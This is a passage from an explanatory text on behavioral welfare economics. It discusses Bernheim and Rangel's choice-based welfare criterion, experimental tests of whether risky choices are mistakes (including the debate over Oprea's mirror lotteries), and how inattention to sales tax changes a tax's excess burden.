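The anchoring model meets both conditions. The analyst can tell whether one bundle of goods beats another by checking only the highest and lowest anchors, since the others fall in between. Present bias violates the condition on menus, because nobody can choose past consumption, and P* then differs from the Pareto criterion. No utility function explains the choices of the person choosing among a, b and c, so she has no self whose preferences the Pareto criterion could use, but P* still applies to her.

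Bernheim warns against thinking of P* as a vote among selves. Two models can predict the same choices while attributing different preferences to the selves. A vote could then come out differently in the two models, but P* would be the same.

### When too little is ranked

The main objection to P* is that it may rank very few options. Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, studies a similar relation that ranks x above y if, when both are available, the person sometimes chooses x and not y but never y and not x. Mandler shows that even slight disagreement between frames can make every possible allocation of goods Pareto optimal. A planner who relies on the Pareto criterion would then have no grounds for preferring one allocation to another.

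For example, suppose an apple is always worth 1 orange to Anna and 1.05 oranges to Ben. Both gain if Anna sells Ben an apple for 1.02 oranges. Now suppose frames can move each person's valuation up or down by 0.1. Anna is sure to gain from selling an apple only if she gets more than 1.1 oranges for it, and Ben is sure to gain from buying one only if he pays less than 0.95. No price satisfies both conditions. The same is true if Ben sells apples to Anna, so every way of dividing the fruit between them is Pareto optimal.

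Bernheim and Rangel knew of an earlier version of Mandler's argument and were not troubled by it, because the set of optimal allocations shrinks as choices become more consistent. In the example, if frames moved each valuation by only 0.01, selling the apple for 1.02 oranges would again be a clear improvement. This is a good answer when frames have little effect, but how small the effect must be depends on how much people's tastes differ. Anna and Ben have similar tastes, so a shift of 0.025 is enough to rule out every trade.

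Another of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems shows how undemanding the criterion can be. If all choices count, then any competitive market equilibrium with profit-maximizing firms is Pareto optimal in a weak sense: no feasible alternative is one that everyone would unambiguously choose over what they have. Ordinary market failures can still overturn this result, but strange consumer behavior can't, so the equilibrium would meet the criterion even if consumers misread product labels. Bernheim and Rangel take the theorem to show that the efficiency of markets depends on how firms behave, not on how consumers do.

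Models of bias don't necessarily do better. The attention model couldn't rank the diner's curry, and *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that, for several such models, more than one version fits a person's choices even when we know their choices from every possible menu.

Some economists have tried to reach a verdict without resolving the disagreement. One idea is to estimate how likely each choice is to be a mistake, and then take an average weighted by those probabilities. Norman's tickets would then have a single expected value between $50 and $60. Bernheim and Taubinsky object that nobody has an objective way to find these probabilities. If most situations confuse people, the unusual choices may be the best ones, so we can't assume that unusual choices are the likely errors.

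Naik and Reck consider a cautious planner, who values a policy less when its effect on welfare varies more across frames. Such a planner might favor a policy worth $55 to Norman in every frame over one worth $40 in one frame and $70 in another. P* wouldn't rank the two policies, and the planner can do so only by adding an attitude to risk that doesn't come from Norman's choices.

### Excluding choices

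The other way to get more answers is to remove situations from the welfare-relevant domain, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. "Never chosen" is easier to satisfy over fewer situations, so pruning can add rankings to P* but can't remove any. If we drop Norman's 4pm order, P* ranks the salad above the sandwich, while dropping his 1pm order instead reverses the ranking.

Analysts therefore still have to decide which choices are mistakes, and Bernheim and Rangel don't deny this. They argue that analysts should state which choices they exclude and, where possible, justify the exclusions with objective evidence, so that others can challenge them. An analyst who says that a policy helps people achieve their "true" preferences has usually excluded some choices without saying so.

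Their method also requires less of the analyst than a model of bias does. In a model with one true preference, the analyst has to keep attributing choices to bias until the rest are consistent. Bernheim and Taubinsky stress that an analyst using P* can stop excluding choices when there is no further evidence of mistakes, even if the remaining choices still conflict. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with different exclusions and report which conclusions change.

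Which choices should go? Bernheim and Rangel examine several rules and find problems with most of them:

- **Keep the choices that are consistent with one another.** This works if a person has one clear pattern and a few exceptions. But Norman may be perfectly consistent at 1pm and perfectly consistent at 4pm, and any single choice is consistent with itself.
- **Keep only simple choices between two options.** People may understand these better, but the choices from pairs in the a, b, c example run in a circle.
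- **Follow what the person usually does.** The result depends on how we count. Ordering at 1:00 and ordering at 1:01 could be two frames or one. And if sellers usually present information confusingly, the rare clear presentation is the better guide.

Asking Norman which of his two orders we should respect doesn't settle the matter, because his answer is another choice that he makes when he is either hungry or full. Adding it to the domain can't produce new rankings unless we also throw out the order it contradicts, and then we have to explain why this choice deserves more weight than the other. If we ask him to choose again to justify that, we face the same problem with his new answer.

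Bernheim and Rangel favor excluding a choice when the person misunderstood the menu. Suppose someone picks x when he hears both options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should follow the choice of x. We need evidence that he couldn't read the description, but we don't need to judge whether x is better than y. Bernheim and Taubinsky would limit exclusions to identifiable mistakes of this kind, though they note that others would also exclude sadistic or immoral choices.

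In extreme cases, such as severe dementia, this rule might exclude nearly everything a person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing the excluded choices with those of people who are otherwise similar but whose decision-making is sound. This is paternalism, as they acknowledge, although it still relies on somebody's choices.

One proposal is to call a situation "provisionally suspect" if hard evidence is missing but most people would agree that the situation is confusing, and to show the results with and without it. Norman understands the menu at both hours, so both orders stay in the domain, and the salad and the sandwich remain unranked.

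## What evidence shows that a choice was a mistake?

Economists can rarely check the cause of an error as easily as they could check whether a room was too dark to read in. They usually have to look for signs that something went wrong.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improvable" instead of "mistaken". A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimize would choose differently. Suppose a commuter takes the same route every day because comparing routes each morning is tiresome. She may not be making a mistake, since the effort she saves could be worth more to her than the minutes she loses. But her choice is improvable, because the planner could pick a better route for her. Economists use tests of optimal attention to study the separate question of whether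 it was sensible for her to save the effort.

A test for improvable choices can justify excluding a choice, but a choice that passes may still be a mistake of a kind the test doesn't cover. False alarms do more harm than missed errors, because an analyst can catch missed errors by adding another test, but more tests can't restore a good choice that the first one excluded. There is also a liberal argument that overruling someone's free choice ought to require strong proof.

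### Where a decision can go wrong

Suppose a person picks an option x from a menu X. She cares about the consequences, y, and F(y | x, I) gives their probabilities if she picks x, given her information I. A function u ranks these probability distributions by how well they serve her aims. The best choice is the x in X with the highest value of u(F(· | x, I)).

In a characterization failure, a person misunderstands which options are available or what they lead to. She chooses as if from a different menu, Z, or relies on the wrong probabilities, G. Norma did this when she took the yellow box because she thought it held bananas.

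In an optimization failure, Norma understands the options but doesn't find the best one. She might know what is in each of forty boxes but compare only the nearest five.

In a judgment failure, a person ranks consequences by the wrong standard, v instead of u. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a failure, though it is easy to write down. Suppose an analyst claims that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. The analyst could show that they care about their health but don't think about it when they buy soda, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't realize what those risks mean for the length and quality of their lives. Each of these would be good evidence of a characterization failure, not a judgment failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the analyst has no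 more facts to offer.

This argument depends on what we count as understanding. A smoker may know the statistics on lung disease but have no idea what years of breathlessness are like. If that counts as a gap in his knowledge, it could be a reason to exclude his choice, but not if he has a fair idea and just isn't very bothered. Even if the distinction is sound, the two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice.

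Optimization failures are also hard to detect when the person understands the options. Someone who struggles to work out how much a risk bothers him might choose the option with the higher average payoff. He would then look less averse to risk than he is, and questions about the options would not reveal the mistake.

### The usual evidence

The most common test is to ask people what they think they are choosing. If Claudia says that her $30 paperback is a hardback, the analyst has good reason not to treat her purchase as evidence of her preferences. This method, which Bernheim and colleagues call characterization assessment, detects only misunderstandings that the analyst thought to ask about, and it can also produce false alarms. For example, some people judge a lottery by its average payoff and others don't. An analyst who doesn't ask about the average will miss errors by people who rely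 on it, while one who does ask will also flag people who get the average wrong but never used it.

An analyst can test whether people understand a general principle instead of asking about particular facts. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2022), Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi tested understanding of compound interest by comparing what people would pay for the same future sum when it was described simply and when it was described in a complicated way.

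For example, $10 invested at 2% a day grows to about $20.40 in 36 days. Suppose a woman values a dollar in 36 days at 75 cents today. She would pay $15.30 for a plain promise of $20.40 on that day. But if she forgets that interest earns interest, she expects the investment to reach only $17.20, and would pay $12.90 for it. The $2.40 gap measures her misunderstanding. We can measure it without deciding whether she is too impatient, because she is equally impatient in both cases.

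The researchers used this measure to compare two versions of a financial education course. Both versions worked equally well by the usual standards of test scores and whether behavior moved in the expected direction, but only one reduced the average size of people's errors. A course can move behavior in the right direction on average by making everyone keener on compound interest, including people who were already too keen. The method is limited because it needs a plain description of the same option, which many real choices don't have.

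Another sign of error is a dominated choice, meaning that the person passed up an option that was at least as good in every respect and better in some. For example, some employees in Handel's study stayed in the worse health plan. A dominated choice is strong evidence of error when the analyst knows everything people care about. But most bad choices are not dominated, and a choice may look dominated only because the analyst left out something that matters to the person.

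Paying more for a national-brand painkiller when a store brand has the same active ingredient and dose may be a mistake, but a buyer might also trust the familiar brand more, or find that it works better because he trusts it. To test whether buyers are misinformed, Bart Bronnenberg and co-authors looked at what experts buy for themselves in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015). Pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over store brands only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. If ordinary shoppers would buy like pharmacists once they knew as much, then a lack of knowledge led them to choose the national brand in about 17 of every 100 headache remedy purchases.

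Comparing experts' choices with other people's can mislead, since experts may differ in their tastes as well as in their knowledge. This is a minor worry for painkillers, because pharmacists presumably want the same thing from a pill as everyone else. It is a greater concern for food. Bronnenberg and co-authors also found that when chefs buy staples such as salt and sugar, the share they devote to national brands is 12 percentage points lower than among similar people who aren't chefs, and that gap may partly reflect taste. The comparison can also miss errors, because experts can share a bias with everyone else.

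Choice reversals, like Norman's, suggest that something may have gone wrong but don't show which choice to exclude. They also can't reveal an error that someone makes every time. People who are nearly indifferent between two options may switch between them without losing anything.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had participants help interpret such inconsistencies. They first asked participants which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. These were axioms of decision theory, such as the rule that rankings should not run in a circle. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit.

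A revised choice is still only another choice. But when participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised theirs, they had seen that their earlier choices conflicted with rules they had agreed to, which gives some reason to trust the later choices more. A person could still agree to a rule because it sounds reasonable, without seeing everything it rules out.

### Three verdicts on the same choices

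All these methods detect only particular kinds of error, so economists have looked for broader methods. Bernheim and colleagues compared characterization assessment with two newer methods. In one, researchers treat a person's low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. In the other, called pattern matching, they look for the same odd behavior in a similar task that has a right answer. The experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

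Researchers applied the methods to two well-known patterns in how people take risks. The first is risk aversion over small sums. Suppose a homeowner pays an extra $100 a year to lower her insurance deductible by $500, and makes a claim once every 25 years on average. The lower deductible saves her an average of $20 a year. The other $80 buys her something she values if she dislikes small risks that much. If she doesn't, a regulator who steered her to the cheaper policy would make her better off.

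The second pattern is the common ratio effect. In one of the tasks, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In a scaled-down version, both chances were one-fifth as large, so people chose between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the person compares u(23) with 0.8u(30) in the original choice and 0.2u(23) with 0.16u(30) in the scaled-down one. Multiplying both sides by 0.2 can't change which is larger, so the person should choose the same way both times. But many people take the certain $23 in the first case and the less likely $30 in the second.

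Each lottery in the experiment was a bag of colored tickets, and participants would receive the amount on one ticket drawn at random. The researchers also made a risk-free version of each choice. In the risk-free version of the first task above, every ticket in one bag paid $23 and every ticket in the other paid "0.8 × $30", which is $24. The draw could not change what either bag paid, so anyone who wanted more money should have taken the second bag.

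The chance of winning varied from 10% to 90%. The certain amount was $1 above the lottery's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would therefore have chosen the certain amount in half of the tasks.

In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each and rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. For each option, they also filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and what that color would pay. One group filled in the tables after making all its choices, and the others filled in each table just before choosing.

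People who filled in the tables before choosing took certain money over a lottery 74% of the time, and took the safer option 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down tasks (the common ratio effect). Only 11% of the tables for lotteries contained an error, and both patterns were stronger where the tables were correct. People with correct tables took the certain money 75% of the time, against 67% for those with errors, and their common ratio effect was 15 points, against 8. By this test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding the lotteries.

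In the risk-free tasks, people chose the smaller payment 11% of the time, and in about a quarter of these cases they had filled in the table perfectly. That is a lot of missed errors for such an easy task, since anyone with a correct table only had to see which of two amounts was larger. Some of these people probably didn't trust their arithmetic, because when only one option needed a calculation, they usually picked the other. Bernheim and colleagues expect the tables to miss even more errors with real lotteries, so the first verdict is far from conclusive.

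The confidence ratings supported a different conclusion. The researchers used ratings from the group that filled in its tables last, so the tables could not affect them. People took the safer option in 43% of the choices they rated below 50 for confidence, compared with 78% of their other choices. The common ratio effect was also reversed, at −15 points in the low-confidence choices and +19 in the others. An analyst who excluded the low-confidence choices would conclude that people are even more averse to small risks than they seem, and that it is a mistake not to show this aversion or the common ratio effect.

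Pattern matching led to the opposite conclusion. People in the same group chose the "safe" option in 64% of the risk-free tasks and 76% of the real lotteries. They also showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 points in the risk-free tasks and 17 in the lotteries. These patterns could only be errors in the risk-free tasks, so an analyst using this method would conclude that they are probably errors in the lotteries too.

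### Why people lack confidence

A person who says "I'm not confident about this choice" may mean that she might have chosen badly. She may also mean that she might lose. To find out which, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for doubting a choice, each with an example about a man named Chris deciding between two social events. Four of the reasons suggest that a planner could do better:

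- not being sure what the options were
- perhaps misapplying one's own criteria
- not having thought enough about what one wants
- having used an unreliable shortcut

The other four do not:

- seeing more than one right way to think about what one wants
- not knowing how an outcome will feel
- having picked something risky
- being almost indifferent

Participants rated how well each reason explained their own doubts. For lotteries, a reason that suggests a bad choice was rated highest in 22% of cases, and a reason that doesn't was rated highest in 87%, with some cases counted in both figures because of ties. The most common answer, in half of all cases, was that the chosen option was risky. This explains why participants were more confident when they took the certain money, since they knew what they would get.

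In the risk-free tasks, the top reason suggested a bad choice in 52% of cases. The same confidence question therefore measures different things in different tasks, which is a serious problem for using it as a general test.

Some people probably misread the list of reasons, just as people misread the confidence question. The researchers estimate that 26% of those who took the certain money gave the riskiness of their choice as their main reason for doubt, although it had no risk. But 83% of participants passed a test on the meaning of the reasons. The researchers also point out that if we can't trust people's explanations of their doubts, we can't rule out innocent explanations, and so shouldn't exclude choices because of those doubts.

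Another possible objection is that the confidence question was too vague. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and others have developed a more precise question about how certain people are that a choice is their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response posted on Enke's website, describes a check that participants must pass first by recognizing that the question is about whether they made their best decision, not whether they will receive the money from the lottery.

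Bernheim and colleagues tried the more precise question on another 349 people, along with the comprehension check that Enke and co-authors had used. Reasons that suggest a bad choice now came top in 38% of cases, and innocent reasons in 81%. The wording may have helped, but most of the doubts still had little to do with choosing badly. This makes confidence ratings a poor reason for excluding choices, though they may still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting when people will respond too weakly to a change in the odds. A narrower question might work better, and the researchers suggest excluding choices when people say they aren't sure what the options were or what they would lead to.

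### Lotteries without the risk

The best-known case for pattern matching comes from Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid whatever was in one box picked at random. As a "mirror", it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who valued this mirror at any other amount made an error that could cost them money.

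With lotteries, people behaved as earlier research would predict. They paid more than the average payoff for small chances of winning and less than the average payoff for large ones, and did the reverse with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. People also showed loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains. Both are central to prospect theory, the most influential psychological theory of choice under risk.

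Oprea found the same behavior with mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more with mirrors also deviated more with lotteries (correlation 0.62). Using 4 boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier changed little. He concluded that these patterns largely come from shortcuts people use when something is hard to value, and that economists should not build them into measures of welfare. Researchers have since made a similar argument about apparent impatience.

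If this is right, it greatly affects welfare analysis. An economist who accepts loss aversion as a preference will count a $100 loss as hurting a person more than a $100 gain helps, while one who agrees with Oprea will treat most of that difference as an error.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of the same amount.

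Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose four people in five correctly value a mirror at $2.50, and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $4.50, which is too high. For a mirror worth $22.50, the overall average is $20.50, which is too low. The median stays correct in both cases. Careless answers can also explain the correlation, because someone who answers at random with mirrors probably does the same with lotteries.

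Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that among people who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the averages still show the patterns and the correlation is about as strong. About three-quarters of the deviations from the correct value went in the direction prospect theory predicts. He had designed the questions to teach people the rules, and errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people worked through them. He thinks wrong answers mostly show a lack of effort, and his theory is about people who put little effort into valuing something.

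That is a fair reply to the charge that people thought the mirrors were lotteries, but a less convincing defense of the conclusion about welfare. If people in this experiment were unusually careless, we can learn little from their errors about the more careful people in earlier studies, who showed the same patterns with lotteries. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* also makes clear that he is questioning what prospect theory describes, not rejecting it as a description of behavior.

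### When people see that there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues could study this confusion more directly, because participants filled in tables that showed how they understood each task. In 12% of the risk-free tasks, people filled in the table as though the payment depended on the draw. In those tasks, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a "common ratio effect" of 23 points. In the other risk-free tasks, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero we would expect without bias.

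The researchers also tried to prevent the confusion. In one experiment, a red box on the screen reminded people that the task involved no risk. Another experiment, with 1,200 people, was closer to Oprea's design. The bags looked the same in both kinds of task, and people received either the amount on one ticket or the total for all the tickets divided by 100. Half of them also saw a reminder.

| Experiment | Safe option, lotteries | "Safe" option, risk-free | Common ratio effect, lotteries | "Common ratio effect", risk-free |
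|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after choosing | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Tables before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder in a red box | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Same bags, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Same bags, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

People's behavior with lotteries hardly changed, but their behavior in the risk-free tasks resembled it less. They still made many errors, choosing the smaller payment 27% of the time in the last experiment in the table, but these errors no longer looked much like risk aversion.

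The remaining parallel could still be evidence that the lottery choices were mistakes if people used the same faulty method in both kinds of task. Bernheim and colleagues found little sign of this. In the red-box experiment, 82% of people said they had done calculations in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% said so for lotteries. Those who calculated in the risk-free tasks made few errors there that looked like risk aversion, yet they were as cautious as anyone else with lotteries. People's calculation errors also didn't favor the "safe" option.

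A better explanation for part of what remained is that people distrust their own arithmetic. In another experiment, the researchers varied which payment appeared as a formula. When the second option was worth more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. When the first option was worth more, it made almost no difference which one required the calculation. A person who avoids a sum she isn't sure of is treating her own possible error as a risk. That is a reason to doubt her choice in the risk-free task, but it doesn't suggest she is wrong to dislike risk in a lottery.

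Oprea argues that errors on comprehension questions mostly reveal a lack of effort. If careless people take the same shortcuts everywhere, people who make no such errors should show weaker patterns with lotteries too. In these experiments their patterns were slightly stronger, although Oprea found the opposite in his own data. Feedback did not remove the confusion, since people who made errors on the practice tables for risk-free tasks were still more likely to misread such tasks later.

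The two studies measured different things, however. Oprea asked people to value lotteries and studied the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, while Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between two options and studied small risks and the common ratio effect. Oprea's case also rests mainly on a correlation of 0.62 between each person's average errors with lotteries and with mirrors. Bernheim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between matching tasks, and 0.08 when people filled in the tables first. But their figures compare single choices, which are much noisier than averages, so we can't compare them directly with Oprea's. Loss aversion could still be largely an error even if aversion to small risks is not.

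Nielsen and Rehbeck's results also leave some doubt about whether the common ratio effect is a mistake. The effect violates an axiom of expected utility theory, and many of their participants wanted to follow such axioms once they saw that their choices conflicted with them. An analyst could reasonably exclude the choices of a person who revises them to follow the axiom, but not those of someone who sees the conflict and keeps both choices.

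The evidence so far gives a regulator no good reason to overrule the homeowner with the low deductible. That would change if it turned out that she believes she makes a claim every three years.

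## What does a tax cost people who overlook it?

A shopper who overlooks sales tax is wrong about a price, which is much easier to check than whether someone dislikes risk too much. American stores usually add the tax at the register, so an economist can put the full price on the shelf, see how far purchases fall, and use the drop to work out what the mistake costs.

Overlooking a tax can leave a buyer worse off but make the tax less wasteful, at least if a dollar is worth as much to the government as it is to the buyer. In the earlier book example, the $10 tax stopped Claudia from buying, and buyers lost $5 more than the government collected. That difference is the tax's excess burden. Now suppose the shop adds the tax at the register and all three buyers overlook it. Claudia pays $40 for a book worth $35 to her, so she ends up $5 worse off than if she hadn't bought it. The tax makes the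 three buyers $30 worse off in total, but the government collects $30, so the excess burden is zero.

### Price tags and beer

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports the founding experiment, run at a supermarket in Northern California where sales tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in early 2006, a second tag below the usual price tag showed the price, the tax and the total for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. The store's managers expected the tags to hurt sales, so they allowed only a short trial on products that were not big sellers.

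The researchers also tested the tags on a class of students, who looked at a photograph of the shelf and wrote down what two items would cost at the register. The share who came within 25 cents of the right total was 18% with ordinary tags and 75% with the new ones.

In the store, weekly sales in the average tagged category fell by 1.30 items compared with the period before, while sales of untagged toiletries rose by 0.84. That is a relative fall of 2.14 items. In two similar stores without the new tags, sales of the same products rose by 0.06 relative to other toiletries. The tags therefore reduced sales by an estimated 2.20 items, or 7.6% of the usual 29.

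To interpret that figure, we need to know how shoppers respond to a price they can see. In this store, a 1% rise in price reduced sales by about 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would have reduced them by 11.7%. Showing the tax produced about 65% of that fall, so shoppers must already have been responding to about 35% of the tax before it was shown.

Economists use theta (θ) for the change in demand that a tax causes, divided by the change that an equal rise in the posted price would cause. Theta is 1 if people take full account of the tax and 0 if they ignore it. A theta of 0.35 means that a 10% sales tax reduces demand as much as a 3.5% price rise.

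The store experiment alone leaves room for doubt. Hundreds of new tags might have put people off for some reason other than the tax. And when the researchers repeated their calculation on thousands of arbitrary combinations of store, period and products, about 7% showed at least as large a fall in sales.

Chetty and colleagues therefore turned to beer, which most American states tax twice. The posted price includes an excise tax, and sellers add sales tax at the register. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed their excise taxes on beer 131 times and their sales taxes 153 times. Averaging across the researchers' estimates, an excise tax that raised the price by 1% reduced beer consumption by 0.84%, while an equal sales tax reduced it by only 0.03%. Part of this gap exists because sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, so people gain less by switching away from beer. Adjusting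 for that raises the sales tax effect to 0.05%, which gives a theta of 0.06. The gap was still there three years after a tax change, so people weren't just slow to learn about the change.

Most shoppers knew about the tax. The researchers surveyed 91 of them outside the supermarket. Three-quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical shopper knew whether the store charged tax on seven of eight products. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a short article with the same main title, gives ignorance a larger role. One shopper in five wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed, and the article attributes 31% of the fall in sales to tags correcting beliefs of this kind. Whether people overlook a tax or don't know about it matters when designing an information campaign, but not when calculating welfare, because theta covers both mistakes.

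### From lost purchases to lost welfare

Theta is at least part of a sufficient statistic, a measurable quantity that is enough to compute a welfare effect without estimating a full model of behavior. Chetty and colleagues need two demand responses to compute this effect. The response to the tax shows how many purchases the tax prevents, and the response to visible prices shows what those purchases were worth to the people who would have made them.

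The second step depends on the assumption that choices reveal what people prefer when prices are fully visible. If shoppers misjudge a shampoo because of its label, for example, the method treats that error as a preference. The researchers also assume that the tax affects people only through what they buy, which leaves out any effort they put into calculating the total. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the visibility of the tax is a frame, and the welfare-relevant domain excludes choices made when the tax is hidden.

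The formula is simplest when sellers' pre-tax price is fixed and there are no income effects, meaning that having less money left over does not change how much of the taxed good people want. Let t be the tax per item, and let S be the slope of demand, here the number of purchases lost for each $1 rise in the visible price. If demand is a straight line:

- People act as if the price had risen by θt, so the tax prevents S × θt purchases.
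- The least valuable of these purchases was worth only just more than the price, and the most valuable was worth θt more. The average surplus on them is therefore ½θt.
- Multiplying the two gives an excess burden of **½ × θ² × t² × S**.

Theta appears squared because overlooking the tax reduces both the number of lost purchases and the average surplus on each.

Suppose the slope is 100 and the tax is $1. If everyone takes full account of the tax, it prevents 100 purchases with an average surplus of 50 cents, so the excess burden is $50. If everyone has a theta of 0.25, they overlook 75 cents of the tax, which is an example of price-metric bias. The tax then prevents 25 purchases with an average surplus of 12.5 cents, and the burden is about $3. An economist who saw 25 lost purchases and assumed that people were fully attentive would put the average surplus at 50 cents and the burden at $12.50,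 four times the actual figure.

If producers would rather cut their price than sell much less, they absorb part of a tax, and they absorb less of it when buyers overlook it. Chetty and colleagues compare two markets in which a tax has the same direct effect on demand. In the first, buyers notice the tax but respond little to any price. In the second, they respond strongly to visible prices but take account of only 30% of the tax. Producers absorb 75 cents of each dollar of tax in the first market and 27 cents in the second, because a small cut in the visible price wins back the lost customers there. Buyers pay the rest, so a tax they overlook can cost them more even when it distorts their choices less.

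### Where the extra money comes from

People who overlook a tax also spend more than they planned, which leaves them less for other things. The formula assumes that each dollar they overspend reduces their welfare by exactly a dollar. That is reasonable for deodorant but not for a large purchase.

Suppose a woman has $100 to divide between cosmetics, at $1 an item, and everything else. For simplicity, we measure her welfare by multiplying the number of cosmetics she buys by the dollars she has left. She does best by splitting her money evenly, for a score of 50 × 50 = 2,500. Then a 20% tax on cosmetics is introduced, and she overlooks it. She still buys 50 items, now for $60, and has $40 left, so her score falls to 50 × 40 = 2,000.

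The government has collected $10. If it had taken that $10 from her directly, she would have split the remaining $90 evenly and scored 45 × 45 = 2,025. Taking about $10.56 directly would have left her as badly off as the tax does. The excess burden is therefore 56 cents, even though she buys as many cosmetics as before. If she had noticed the tax, she would have bought about 42 items and the burden would have been 38 cents, so her inattention makes the tax more wasteful in this case.

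In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018) conclude that the simple formula still works if the good is a small share of spending, or if people buy it fairly often and can check their budget between purchases. The main exceptions are large, infrequent purchases. Someone who forgets the tax on a car may have to cut back sharply on other things for months.

### Why the average misleads

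A theta of 0.25 could mean that everyone takes account of a quarter of the tax, or that a quarter of people take full account of it and the rest ignore it. Demand falls by the same amount in both cases, but the welfare loss is quite different.

In the earlier example, the tax is $1 and the slope is 100. If attentive and inattentive people value the good similarly, the attentive quarter of buyers accounts for a quarter of the slope, or 25. They respond to the whole dollar, so the tax prevents 25 purchases with an average surplus of 50 cents, while the other buyers purchase as much as before.

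| Who takes account of the tax | Purchases lost | Average surplus on each | Excess burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in full | 100 | 50 cents | $50.00 |
| Everyone, a quarter of it | 25 | 12.5 cents | $3.13 |
| A quarter of people, in full | 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 |

When everyone is equally inattentive, the tax deters only the people who value the good least. When attention varies, some people can end up buying the good while others who value it more do not. For example, someone who notices the tax doesn't buy the good, though they value it at 90 cents above the pre-tax price, while someone who overlooks the tax buys it, though they value it at only 5 cents above that price.

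Each group's loss depends on the square of its own theta, so the total burden is ½ × t² × S multiplied by the mean of theta squared. That mean equals the square of the average theta plus the variance, which measures how much theta differs between people. In the last row of the table, the square of the average is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the mean of theta squared is 0.25. An economist who assumed that everyone was fully attentive and counted the 25 lost purchases would get the same burden, so correcting for the average mistake would make the estimate worse in this case.

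When some people pay less attention to a tax than others, it can create an excess burden even if the amount for sale is fixed, as with seats at a concert. If everyone responds to the tax equally, the pre-tax price falls until the same people buy seats as would have without the tax, and there is no excess burden. But if only some people overlook the tax, they take seats from attentive people who would have enjoyed the concert more.

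### Measuring how much attention varies

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones prove that ordinary demand data cannot reveal this variance, since total purchases can be the same whether or not people differ. So they ran an online shopping experiment, which 4,328 people from 45 states completed. Participants saw 20 household products, such as cleaning supplies, and used a slider to give the highest tag price at which they would buy each one. They did this twice. The first time, one group faced no tax, another faced their city's sales tax, and a third faced triple that tax. The second time, nobody faced a tax.

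Some participants received a $20 budget, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions at a randomly chosen price, so answering honestly was in their interest. The instructions described the tax as the participant's local rate, or triple that rate, without giving a number.

The difference between a person's two answers gives an estimate of theta. Suppose a woman would pay $10 for a detergent without tax. With an 8% tax, she should accept a tag price of no more than $9.26, which comes to $10 at the register. If she says $9.80 instead, she has accounted for about a quarter of the tax. The researchers also corrected for a tendency to give lower prices the second time, which they could measure in the group that never faced a tax.

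Their main analysis covers the 2,998 people who remained after exclusions, mostly of the 29% who could not correctly say which tax applied. Average theta was 0.25 with the standard tax and 0.48 with the triple tax. Including people who had misunderstood the instructions lowered these figures to about 0.11 and 0.29, but attention still rose with the tax. The estimates are also more precise than the earlier ones. By the researchers' rough calculation, the standard error of theta was about 0.10 for the standard tax here, compared with 0.18 in the supermarket study and 0.67 for beer. The beer data are better evidence that people underreact to sales tax than of how much they underreact.

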